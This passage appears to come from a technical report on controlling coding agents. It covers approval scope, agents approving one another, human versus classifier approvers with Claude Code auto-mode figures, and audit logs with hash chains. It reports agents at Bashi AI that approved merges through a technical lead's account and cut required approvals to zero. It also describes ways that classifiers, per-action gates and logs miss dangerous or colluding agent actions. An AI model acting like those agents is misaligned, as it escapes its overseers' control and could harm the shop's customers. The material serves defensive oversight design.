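Design review had missed both defects. The reusable approval looked like an ordinary pass in the results until a test used the same approval twice. The benchmark also showed that the log lost records when several programs wrote to it at once, and that an undefined variable made part of the gate reject everything. That last defect made the system look stricter, so a team that counted only blocked attacks would have mistaken it for an improvement.

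The shop already has a similar protection for pull requests. The "Dismiss stale approvals" setting in its GitHub ruleset cancels an approval when somebody adds code. The gate extends this protection to scripts and commands, which may run without going through a pull request.

### Files behind the approved file

A digest of `refund_batch.py` covers only that file, but the script also uses the price-rounding function in `shared/money.py`. If somebody edits that function after the maintainer has approved the script, the script's digest will still match, the executor will run it, and 200 customers will get the wrong amount.

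Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, argues that an approval must cover every repository file that the run is configured to read. For a task $t$ in a repository $R$, this is the authority set $A(R,t)$. It includes the approved file, any scripts or settings it refers to, and whatever those refer to in turn. If $S$ is the set of files the approval covers, then:

$$
\text{sound}: \; A(R,t) \subseteq S \qquad\qquad \text{exact}: \; S = A(R,t)
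$$

A sound approval ensures that nothing the run reads can change unnoticed. If a tool loads every file in a folder, the approval must also cover the folder's list of files, because otherwise somebody could add a file unnoticed. An exact approval covers only what the run reads, so unrelated edits don't cancel it.

Hossen studied 20 public repositories, each with a file that somebody might approve, usually a GitHub workflow. Out of 5,251 commits (saved changes), 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file itself didn't change. These were ordinary changes with no attacker involved. Hossen chose repositories whose approved file relies on others, so the figure doesn't apply to repositories in general. One repository in the sample supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share drops to 43.6%.

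To show what could go wrong, Hossen edited local copies of two of the repositories. In one, a change to a cloud configuration file gave a deployed role permission to write to a storage bucket. In the other, a one-line change to a settings file cut the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, while a check on the authority set rejected them.

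Wider coverage means more frequent requests for approval:

| What the approval covers | What cancels it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The approved file | A change to that file (246 of 5,251 commits) | Misses changes to other files the run reads |
| The authority set | A change to any file in the set (542 of 5,251) | Somebody has to list the files correctly |
| The whole commit | Any change in the repository | Cannot stay valid while work continues |

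Hossen recommends approving a whole commit and running exactly that commit wherever possible. This works for the kettle refunds, which run once, but not for standing approvals, such as the rule that lets the feature agent run `pytest` without asking. That rule matches only the text of the command, not the contents of any file, so it stays valid however much the tests change.

The same finding applies to the shop's code owner file. The platform team owns `.github/workflows/`, but if a deployment workflow calls a script in `scripts/`, only the general `*` line covers that script. A rule that covered only the approved file would have detected 246 of Hossen's 542 relevant commits.

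Listing the files is the hard part. A manual check of Hossen's 30 candidate sets left only 8 unchanged. It corrected 12 and excluded 10, mostly because Hossen could not complete the list. Agents also had trouble. In June 2026, Hossen had Codex and Claude Code write approval records for four tasks, which produced 62 usable records, each of which could cover several files. The digest was correct in 61. Of the 62 records, 59 covered every necessary file in the agent's workspace, but only 24 of those covered no unnecessary files. For one deployment using Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, 16 runs produced five different lists. Two of Claude Code's lists included none of the 42 Terraform files.

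Newer models may do better than the ones Hossen used, but a badly incomplete list looks as valid in the record as a complete one. Asking the agents to flag the harder cases didn't help either. When told to report if one file was not enough, they did so in 15 of 16 runs on a task where one file was enough. Hossen therefore wants the gate to calculate the digest itself and to treat the agent's list only as a proposal. A reliable list could come from the deployment tool's own record of its inputs or from a list that people have reviewed. The gate could also cover whole folders, though this would lead to some unnecessary requests.

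For standing approvals, the shop could do this for its few most dangerous operations and maintain the lists by hand. Even a complete list would leave out things the run gets from elsewhere, such as downloaded packages, passwords and the current state of the cloud, so those need separate controls.

### Agents that approve one another

A common objection is that separating duties between agents achieves little if the agents can approve one another's work. A person cannot approve her own request, but Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that an agent can in effect do so by sending the request through another agent. In its example, one agent drafts a payment instruction, a second checks the format and a third submits whatever the second has passed. Each agent's permission is modest enough to pass a review, but together they can make payments, which nobody authorised any of them to do.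 Bashi AI's agents didn't need a second agent, because they could approve merges through the technical lead's account.

A company may have one agent write code, another review it and a third approve the deployment. The technology newsletter ctoadvisor, in *Agentic Separation of Duties*, doubts that these agents are independent. If all three use the same model and permission system, a mistake by the first may well get past the others.

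Kovrr's main answer is to put agents that propose changes and agents that approve them in different trust tiers, with no chain of delegation between them. It also recommends giving each agent in a chain a narrower token that expires, and stopping a task that passes through too many agents or uses too many tool calls. Kovrr sells software for governing AI agents and offers no measurements, so its suggestions are reasonable but untested. Taken literally, the tier rule would stop a maintainer from assigning any work to an agent, since she can approve changes and the agent proposes them. A workable version would let her delegate everything except the permission to approve. The shop's constraint between the maintainer role and the agent roles does roughly this, as long as agents never use a maintainer's account.

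Jing's design avoids part of the problem because the gate is a fixed program that another agent cannot persuade. The auditor, which might be a model, cannot approve anything. The 7.7% figure already assumes that somebody grants every request for approval, so using a compliant second agent as the approver would not have made it worse.

Kovrr's payment example is harder for the gate, because the gate checks actions one at a time and each of the three actions would pass. Jing did not test agents acting together and explicitly excludes collusion between them. To catch the combination, a gate would have to track what a whole group of agents has done on a task. The ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose works somewhat like this for access to data, since starting a helper agent does not reset the session's history. For payments, the shop would have to write a similar rule itself, such as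 requiring a person to approve the amount and recipient of every payment, however many agents have checked it first.

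## Who may approve a high-risk change: a person, a rule or another model

A gate can hold a risky change until a person, a fixed rule or another model approves it, but a company still has to choose which approver to use.

The best argument for having a person approve a high-risk change is that she can judge intent. Suppose a developer asks the agent to record a reason for each refund, and the agent also raises the refund limit. The code works and the tests pass, but the payments lead knows that nobody asked for a higher limit. The shop can also hold her accountable by asking her to explain her decision and removing her approval rights if she was careless.

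A fixed rule takes almost no effort to apply and gives the same result every time. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) gives the example of Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating outside packages. GitHub's instructions include a workflow that merges an update based on its metadata, such as whether it is only a patch release. The rule does not check what the new code does, so it is predictable but would also let a malicious patch through.

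Unlike a simple rule, a model can examine what an action does, and it can do so for every action without fatigue. An approving model can also be separate from the one doing the work, unlike the models that Jing told to seek approval for their own actions.

### How much people can review

People have limited time for reviews. Suppose the shop has grown, and its agents now open 200 pull requests a day, 15% of them in high-risk code domains. If each review takes 20 minutes, the daily load is:

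$$
200 \times 0.15 \times 20 \text{ minutes} = 600 \text{ minutes} = 10 \text{ hours}
$$

Five maintainers could manage this with two hours a day each. With only two, each high-risk pull request would get eight minutes. Reviewing all 200 pull requests properly would take almost 67 hours a day. These numbers are only illustrative, but the workload depends heavily on the 15% share. It would double if the shop widened its protected paths to cover 30% of pull requests, or required two approvals for each high-risk one.

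People also have to answer permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by 26 March 2026 (gu-log, 2026), gives the same 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. One plausible reason is that people can compare a plan with what they wanted, but often can't do the same with a shell command.

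*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) examines these habits in more detail through a survey of 203 coding-agent users. The researchers recruited participants over five weeks in August and September through social media, referrals and Prolific, a paid survey platform. They received 583 submissions but discarded nearly two-thirds, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. Half of the remaining respondents used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code.

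The questionnaire covered how much autonomy developers gave their agents, when they stepped in, how they reviewed code and how demanding they found supervision. It also covered how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing deployment or database settings.

Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one of these types without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet or connected tools and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files. Careful code review made surprisingly little difference:

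| Respondents | Often approved some type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Reviewed code less carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |

The gap is small enough to be chance. Among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

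The survey answers are self-reported, so respondents may have misremembered, and they judged for themselves what counted as close review. A quick "yes" to a familiar, harmless command can be sensible. The survey did not cover allow rules, which change how often an approval prompt appears, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general. The survey is good evidence that reviewing code and approving actions are separate habits, but it does not measure how many harmful actions were approved.

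Developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of change without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents could show a similar preview of what an action will affect. This seems worth trying, though they present it as a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy respondents gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as documentation and security work, accounted for only 2.1%. If each developer decides which changes need approval, one may review a migration closely while another lets the same migration through unreviewed. A shared rule about which changes need approval would at least remove that source of variation.

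### The classifier behind auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, takes over most approvals. Permission rules still apply first, but Claude Code temporarily ignores some very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

File reads and searches need no check. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because a developer can review and undo them through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, the use of outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

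The check has two stages. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides. When it blocks an action, Claude Code prompts the agent to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, a person must take over approvals.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes the results of tool calls, because injected instructions usually arrive there. The classifier may therefore lack the information to trace a detail's source. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

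Anthropic's March figures show the effect of the second stage:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

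The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday work, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's history. The model most often went wrong in judging intent, and the need for that judgement is the main argument for a human approver.

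### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August, Anthropic reported a direct comparison between human testers and the classifier. An outside research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

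Anthropic's totals are detailed enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check was most needed. The share of dangerous commands they refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is some of the most direct evidence of consent fatigue in coding work.

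The study probably understates how careful people are in their own work. The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, and a maintainer who gets 30 requests a day about payment code is in a different position from somebody clicking through dozens of routine prompts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that customers on its business plans who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

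Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because another model graded the harm and users chose their own mode.

The classifier's results also vary widely between tests. On synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of a separate test, reports that the classifier missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from software operations. That figure should be treated with caution, and the test predates Anthropic's August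 results. Still, a catch rate measured on obvious dangers is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches ambiguous ones.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The bigger limitation for the shop is that edits inside the project skip the classifier, so the feature agent could edit `shared/money.py` without the prompt that Manual mode produces. The shop could restore the prompt with an ask rule for `shared/`. Otherwise, the tests or code review would have to catch a wrong refund amount.

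### What four agent tools require before a merge

Anthropic's experiment covers commands, while Farrag and Saber studied what vendors say their tools require for merges. They collected 121 documents, including GitHub's pages on repository controls, 18 terms of service and other policy documents, and product documentation for GitHub Copilot cloud agent, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin (Cognition's coding agent). They compared what the documents say about nine events: task assignment, plan approval, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, review, approval, merge and deployment.

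For each check, they asked whether it is compulsory and whether a person performs it. Oversight frameworks often put both on one scale, from full human control to none, but the answers can vary independently:

| | A person performs the check | A program or model performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Required approvals on GitHub | Required tests, or Cursor's approving agent |
| Optional | Advice to review before merging | Cursor's Bugbot, which comments on pull requests |

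A second person classified 13 of the mechanisms without seeing the original answers. The two sets of answers matched on whether a check was compulsory in 12 of 13 cases, and on who performed it in 11 of 12.

At merge, the four tools take three positions:

| Position | Tool | What the documentation describes |
|---|---|---|
| A person has to act | GitHub Copilot cloud agent | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request |
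| A person has to act | Claude Code in auto mode | The classifier blocks the merge of a pull request that no person has approved, unless somebody retries it with a manual approval |
| An agent may approve | Cursor | An agent can approve pull requests below a chosen risk threshold |
| Advice only | Devin | Cognition recommends human review |

Outside auto mode, Claude Code's documentation also advises but does not require people to review changes before merging. Where approvals are required, GitHub adds a safeguard by barring the person who requested Copilot's work from approving it.

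Cursor's product, PR Routing & Approval, rates the risk of each pull request. An administrator sets the highest risk level that the product's agent may approve, along with other criteria. The agent approves pull requests that meet these criteria, unless one of Cursor's AI reviewers has found something that needs a person's attention. If a pull request changes the approval policy, the agent applies the old version of the policy or, failing that, leaves the decision to a person. Cursor says the product doesn't replace a full code review. Farrag and Saber infer that it is off until somebody configures it.

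If an agent approved the 170 lower-risk pull requests each day, the shop's maintainers could spend their ten hours on the other 30. But if 2% of those 170 were really high-risk, three or four dangerous changes a day could merge without anyone reading them. Edits to the price-rounding function could well be among them, because a small edit to a shared helper looks routine.

A rule-based merge bot can make the same mistake, since it doesn't examine the code. Farrag and Saber consider it new for a model to judge the content of a particular change and then issue an approval, which the documented record doesn't distinguish from a person's. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approvals, added in September, is similar. Anthropic is more cautious in its own work. Manji notes that its review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve them.

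A person may still be responsible for a change that a model approves. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, even though the approval product does some of that evaluation. Farrag and Saber relate such arrangements to the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. But requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person has real control. Farrag and Saber observe that GitHub's approval button for running workflows requires someone to click it but doesn't make them read the code first.

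The study describes documentation rather than what teams do, and documentation is easy to misread. The first reading missed the merge gate in Claude Code's auto mode, which only a later reader noticed. Vendors also say that 13 of the 15 compulsory checks can be switched on or off by users, or bypassed by some users.

### Fixed rules about when to ask

A rule doesn't have to approve anything to be useful. It can also determine which actions need a person's approval, as it does in PegasusAI Studio, a web platform where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three levels of autonomy:

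| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Assist | Answer questions and propose changes, which the user applies |
| Approve | Act by itself in the user's project, but ask before riskier actions |
| Autopilot | Act without asking |

The default is "approve". The agent can read logs and documentation freely and can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. It always asks before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a change to its own configuration there could loosen its permissions. It also asks before submitting any computation to the shared machines, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

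These rules produce few prompts, each for an action with consequences outside the project. The shop could treat deployments and scripts that touch live payments the same way. It would still need code review for `payments/`, because a rule based on PegasusAI Studio's would let the agent edit any file in the project.

Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any type of action to autopilot, and first want evidence that agents can carry it out reliably without human correction. To gather that evidence, PegasusAI Studio records what happens after a failed computation, including whether the user asked the agent for help and whether the next run worked. It then asks the user if the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The team had no answers to report yet, and the platform's users so far are mostly its developers and their collaborators.

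A sensible arrangement for the shop would combine rules, a model and people. Fixed rules would list the folders and operations that always need a person's approval, a model would check every change and could block it but not approve it, and maintainers would decide on the high-risk changes. Nobody has tested this combination against its alternatives.

### A test that would settle the dispute

The missing measurement is the share of harmful changes that each kind of approver catches in each risk class. For an approver $a$ and a class $c$, such as payments or documentation:

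$$
\text{catch rate}_{a,c} = \frac{\text{harmful changes in } c \text{ that } a \text{ refuses}}{\text{all harmful changes in } c \text{ that } a \text{ examines}}
$$

A single catch rate for all harmful changes could mislead. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful changes break links in help pages and ten cause payment errors. An approver that catches every broken link and no payment errors scores 90%. The test also has to measure how long each approver takes and how often it refuses good changes, because an approver that refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

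A single company would struggle to collect enough real cases. If 1% of the shop's 30 daily high-risk pull requests were harmful, the shop would see about three harmful changes every ten working days. Measuring a catch rate of around 80% to within five percentage points would require roughly 250 harmful changes, which would take more than three years to collect.

Researchers could get results sooner by planting harmful changes among ordinary ones in a copy of a real repository. A person, a set of rules and a model would each examine the same changes. The human reviewers should know the codebase and have a normal day's workload, since Anthropic's testers did worse as prompts accumulated. Some of the planted changes should be ambiguous, such as a database migration that the request might or might not have covered. Researchers should record which harmful changes got past each combination of approvers,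 because a second approver helps only if it catches what the first missed.

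## What audit logs record and what they can prove

When a harmful change gets past every approver, a company has to work out what happened from its records. Suppose the shop's accountant notices in May that customers can claim refunds above the limit, and the faulty line of code dates from the previous October. The shop needs to know who asked for the change, which agent wrote it, who approved it and whether the same agent made the mistake elsewhere.

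An event log has a short entry for each significant action, such as opening or merging a pull request. A session transcript records one agent run step by step, with the commands, their output and the model's messages. For the refund limit change, the event log might show that the feature agent opened the pull request at 10:40 and that the payments lead approved it at 11:15. The transcript might show that the agent raised the limit because a test kept failing.

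GitHub recommends sending event logs to a separate monitoring system for long-term storage. It also suggests reading transcripts to diagnose failures, check that new settings work, and spot-check repositories that hold secrets or deployment code. In a transcript, the commands and their output are better evidence than the model's explanations. The agent tool records each command as it runs, but a model's explanation can have little to do with its choice.

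Bashi AI needed both an event log and transcripts. Its agents used the technical lead's account to change branch protection, so the changes would have appeared under the lead's name in an event log, but the transcripts indicated that the agents had made them.

### What GitHub records about an agent

GitHub names each event after a category and an operation, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, so `pull_request.create` means that somebody opened a pull request. Four fields matter most for agents in GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*:

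| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `action` | What the agent did |
| `actor_is_agent` | Whether an AI agent did it |
| `agent_session_id` | The session that produced the event |
| `user` | The person who started the work |

The session ID should let an administrator collect all the events from one run, but it may not appear in every event. Farrag and Saber found it in only one of the field lists on GitHub's general events page, the list for `pull_request.create`. They also found a field, `actor_is_bot`, that GitHub doesn't define on either page, so a reader can't tell which programs count as bots.

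These entries don't identify the files an agent changed, so the shop can't find agent changes to `payments/` by searching the audit log alone. GitHub advises identifying the files by matching the entries with webhook payloads, the messages it sends to other programs when something happens in a repository.

The Git history contains more about the code itself. Each Copilot commit names the developer as co-author and carries a signature. The signature is good evidence that Copilot made the commit and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show what the agent read or ran beforehand. In March, GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) introduced a line in each commit message, `Agent-Logs-Url`, that links to the session log. The log shows the model's reasoning and the tools it used.

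By default, Claude Code adds a co-author line naming the model, according to Farrag and Saber, but users can switch it off. Anyone can also type such a line into a commit message. Without a signature, the line is useful but weak evidence of who wrote the code.

### Retention and export

By May, much of October's record may be out of reach:

| Record | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Agent events in the enterprise audit log | 180 days |
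| Git events, such as pushes, in the audit log | 7 days |
| Administrators' list of agent sessions | 28 days |
| Copilot prompts, responses and tool calls, on request | 48 hours |
| Commits and pull requests | No stated expiry |

GitHub says the link from a commit to its session log is permanent, but the announcement gives no retention period for the log itself. The shop may not be able to open the log seven months later.

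GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a service, opened in July, that sends prompts, responses and tool calls to a company's own monitoring system. It covers Copilot in code editors, on the command line and in the cloud agent. Companies can also request the last 48 hours of data through an API. GitHub's governance guidance, which describes transcripts as viewable only on its website with no way to export them, is therefore partly out of date.

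The preview is open only to large customers that have centrally managed accounts or whose data GitHub stores in a chosen region. Each streamed record includes up to 1 MB of the body of a request or response. GitHub trims longer bodies and marks the record as truncated. The listed fields don't include `agent_session_id`, so an investigator may have to match these records to audit events by user and time.

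All of this concerns Copilot. The shop's feature agent runs Claude Code on its own virtual machine and reaches GitHub through an ordinary account, so the shop has to write its own logs if it wants a full record of the agent's work.

### A record for one payment change

The shop's gate could write this entry when the refund change merges (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-29T11:20:04Z",
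  "change": "PR-1842",
  "requester": "user-0417",
  "agent": "feature-agent",
  "model_version": "example-model-2026-09",
  "role": "feature",
  "policy_version": "4e1b...",
  "decision": "approval required",
  "approver": "user-0032",
  "change_digest": "9f2c...",
  "result": "merged",
  "session": "s-7731",
  "previous_hash": "7c20..."
}
```

Each of the main fields answers a question that somebody may ask in May:

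| Field | Later question |
|---|---|
| Requester | Who can explain what the change was for? |
| Agent | Which account should we disable, and what else did it change? |
| Model version | Did other changes come from the same model? |
| Role | Was the agent entitled to propose payment changes? |
| Policy version | Which rules applied that day? |
| Decision | Did the gate allow the change, refuse it or ask a person? |
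| Approver | Who accepted the change, and was it somebody other than the requester? |
| Digest of the change | Is the code now in production the code that person approved? |
| Result | Did the change merge, fail or stay out? |
| Time | Did the approval come before the merge? |

GitHub's agent fields record the requester, the agent and the action. The organisation has to add the model version, role, policy version and decision from its own systems. The agent should not fill in any of these fields, because a mistaken or hijacked agent could enter false values. The model version can come from the agent tool's configuration, and the identities from the login system.

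The policy version can be a digest of the rules file. Jing stores digests of the gate's code and its policy where the agent cannot write, so that an investigator can detect later edits to either. When a request expires unanswered, Jing's system does not attribute the refusal to any individual. The shop should do the same, since naming the maintainer on duty would suggest she had made a decision.

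A Git commit ID can serve as the digest of the change, because Git calculates it from the files and the history behind them. If GitHub combines several commits into one when merging, the combined commit gets a new ID, and the audit log should record both the original and new IDs.

The gate should write a separate entry at each stage, when the event happens. A log that records only merges would omit the feature agent's refused attempt to propose a migration, and repeated refusals of this kind can be the first sign that something has gone wrong. An entry reconstructed at the end of the task would also depend on whatever information the system had retained until then.

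### What a hash chain detects

Anybody who can edit an ordinary log file can replace `user-0032` with another name. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is another name for a digest, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it:

$$
h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})
$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, the two bars mean "joined to", and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. For the refund change, the chain might have three entries, with invented and much shortened hashes:

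| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate asks for approval | 0000 | a1f3 |
| 2 | The payments lead approves | a1f3 | 7c20 |
| 3 | GitHub merges the change | 7c20 | e95b |

If somebody changes the approver in entry 2, the hash of the new content is 44d8, which doesn't match the stored 7c20. The forger can replace the stored value with 44d8, but it then won't match the 7c20 recorded in entry 3. If the forger removes entry 2, entry 3 still contains 7c20, but the entry now before it has the hash a1f3.

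Other kinds of tampering leave a valid chain. If the forger deletes entry 3, the first two still match and nothing shows that a third existed. A forger who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every hash after it. The chain also can't show that the agent ran a command if no program logged it.

An outside copy of the latest hash closes two of these gaps:

| What happens to the log | Chain alone | Chain with an outside copy of e95b |
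|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters entry 2 | Detected | Detected |
| Somebody removes entry 2 | Detected | Detected |
| Somebody deletes entry 3 | Missed | Detected |
| Somebody alters entry 2 and recalculates the rest | Missed | Detected |
| No program writes an entry | Missed | Missed |

The hash is enough to expose the tampering, but the shop needs a full outside copy to recover the original entries. The shop also has to copy the log often, because with hourly copies a forger has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed. The person who runs the log must not also control the copy.

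NIST's control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Its optional additions include storing records on a physically separate system, protecting their integrity with cryptography, and letting only a few of the privileged users manage the logs.

The shop already has one hash chain, because every Git commit ID depends on the ID of the commit before it. Each developer's copy of the repository is an outside copy, and a force push is equivalent to rewriting the log. The shop can therefore show fairly reliably what changed in `payments/`. Git doesn't record who approved the change or which rules applied, so the separate log matters most for those.

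### Copies of GitHub's log

GitHub can send a company's audit log to outside storage as events happen, and the company can keep that copy as long as it likes, but the copy can have gaps. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, GitHub keeps seven days of events for a paused stream. After a ten-day pause, the stream resumes from a week back, so the copy lacks the first three days. After three weeks, the stream resumes from the present, and the copy lacks everything from the pause.

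GitHub checks each audit log stream every 24 hours and emails the company's owners if the configuration is wrong. The owners then have six days to fix it before GitHub may drop events, according to *Audit Log Streaming Health Check is Generally Available* (2024). The company should make sure someone reads these emails, including during holidays.

The stream may also contain duplicate events, because GitHub resends events when it can't confirm they arrived. An investigator has to remove the duplicates before counting merges.

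### Events that never reach the log

The API request stream described in GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025) deliberately excludes requests to public repositories. In the attack that Parkinson and colleagues cite, an agent read private repositories and then published their contents. The stream could include the reads but would omit any API request that published the contents to a public repository. The publication might still appear as a different event, such as a new pull request.

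Some gaps in what administrators can see are accidental. From 26 November to 8 December 2025, company administrators could not list agent sessions on GitHub's AI controls page. GitHub's *Potential disruption with our Agent Control Plane UI Settings* (2025) attributes this to a configuration error that stopped the data from reaching the page. The audit log still worked, so administrators who also checked it would have seen more than those who checked only the list.

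Jing measured a more basic fault in the four-role system's own log. When the tests ran one at a time, every action left a complete set of entries. When several processes wrote to the log at once, many entries disappeared:

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost at first | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

Another 12 lines were torn, with only part of an entry surviving. The fix was a lock that lets only one process write at a time and makes it save its entry to disk before the next one starts. Jing repeated the test five times at each level and found no further losses, though each write took about 4.5 times as long.

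These rates come from a stress test on one computer. The shop's agents would write at the same instant much less often, so the shop should expect lower losses. But collisions are most likely when many agents are busy, as they might be during an emergency fix, when the shop would particularly want a complete log.

A hash chain might not reveal these losses. If one process overwrites another's entry before a third process has used that entry's hash, the surviving entries can still form a valid chain. Jing's log reader also skipped damaged lines silently, so nobody would have known that entries were missing without a separate count.

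The shop could compare its log with Git every night. Each merge that changes `payments/` should have an entry marked "merged", and each such entry should have a matching commit. This would catch a lost merge record within a day. It wouldn't catch lost records of actions that leave no trace outside the log, such as reading a password file.

A complete log can also become too slow to search. Jing's gate searches the log before it acts, and a few hundred decisions a day would produce about 50,000 entries within a month or two. At that size, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds because the program read the whole file. Reading the file backwards cut this to under one millisecond. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, and Jing warns that an attacker could slow the gate down by repeatedly asking about very old approvals.

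### What an approval proves

An approval record shows that a change was approved from an account with the right permission, but not who or what was using the account. At Bashi AI, agents submitted some of the approvals through the technical lead's account. Even if the payments lead submitted the approval herself, the record can't show that she noticed or understood the new refund limit.

Vendors' terms of service nevertheless depend on that understanding. GitHub's terms for individual users, for example, make them responsible for reviewing, testing and validating AI output before they use it. Farrag and Saber looked for a record of such checks at any stage from task assignment to deployment, and found none in the documentation for any of the four agent tools. The closest was a GitHub automation that sorts incoming issues and records a reason for each action, but it covers only changes to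 the issue, such as its labels, not changes to code.

They also found that the audit log entry for a submitted review has no field for the review's state, so an approval and a comment look the same. The log goes back only 180 days, so they conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody can establish from the published record who endorsed the change and on what basis.

The claim about who endorsed the change is too strong. GitHub keeps reviews on the pull request as well as in the audit log. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* describes each review as having a state, which separates approvals from comments. GitHub also gives the submission time and the commit the reviewer saw. In May, the shop could still open October's pull request and find the payments lead's approval. But if nobody had to approve the change, a maintainer could have read and merged it without leaving any record of having read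 it.

Farrag and Saber argue that the basis for an approval is usually missing from the record. They cite a study by Peralta and colleagues that started from 9,799 agent pull requests with human review and examined 717 by hand. The study found no visible interaction in 5.5% of the merged requests and no discernible reason for the decision in 33.1% of the rejected ones. Missing comments don't prove that nobody read the code.

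The shop could require approvers to write down what they checked. Farrag and Saber discuss the objection that a compulsory statement records compliance rather than judgement, and after a week every approver might paste the same sentence. A specific question would be harder to answer without thinking. For a change to refund code, the shop could require approvers to state the largest refund the new code allows. Their answer would either reveal a misreading before the merge or give modest evidence that they understood the change. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents' pull requests.

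### Whether a log can prevent harm

An audit log does little to stop a single fast action. If a script refunds 2,000 customers in a few seconds, a perfect log entry doesn't bring the money back. The shop shouldn't accept a log as a substitute for a merge gate or a sandbox.

Somebody who sees a harmful action in the log soon enough can still prevent the next one. GitHub suggests alerts for agent changes to workflow files, attempts to bypass repository rules, and changes to the secrets that agents use. An alert could have warned Bashi AI's team when a script first set the required number of approvals to zero. But GitHub's suggested alert for bypassed rules checks for `actor_is_agent`, so agents working through a person's account would probably not have triggered it. The shop should send an alert for every change to the rules on `main`, whoever appears to have made it.

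A gate can also depend on its log. Jing's single-use approvals, for example, work only if the system can check which ones have already been used. The shop could have the gate write a log entry before each risky action and refuse the action if the write fails. A full disk would then block every risky action, so the rule makes sense for scripts that handle live payments but probably not for help pages.

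The log also reduces the work after a failure. Once the shop has traced the refund error to one agent and model version, it can list every other payment change they made. If the log didn't record the agent and model version, somebody would have to reread every payment change since October.

### Secrets and personal data

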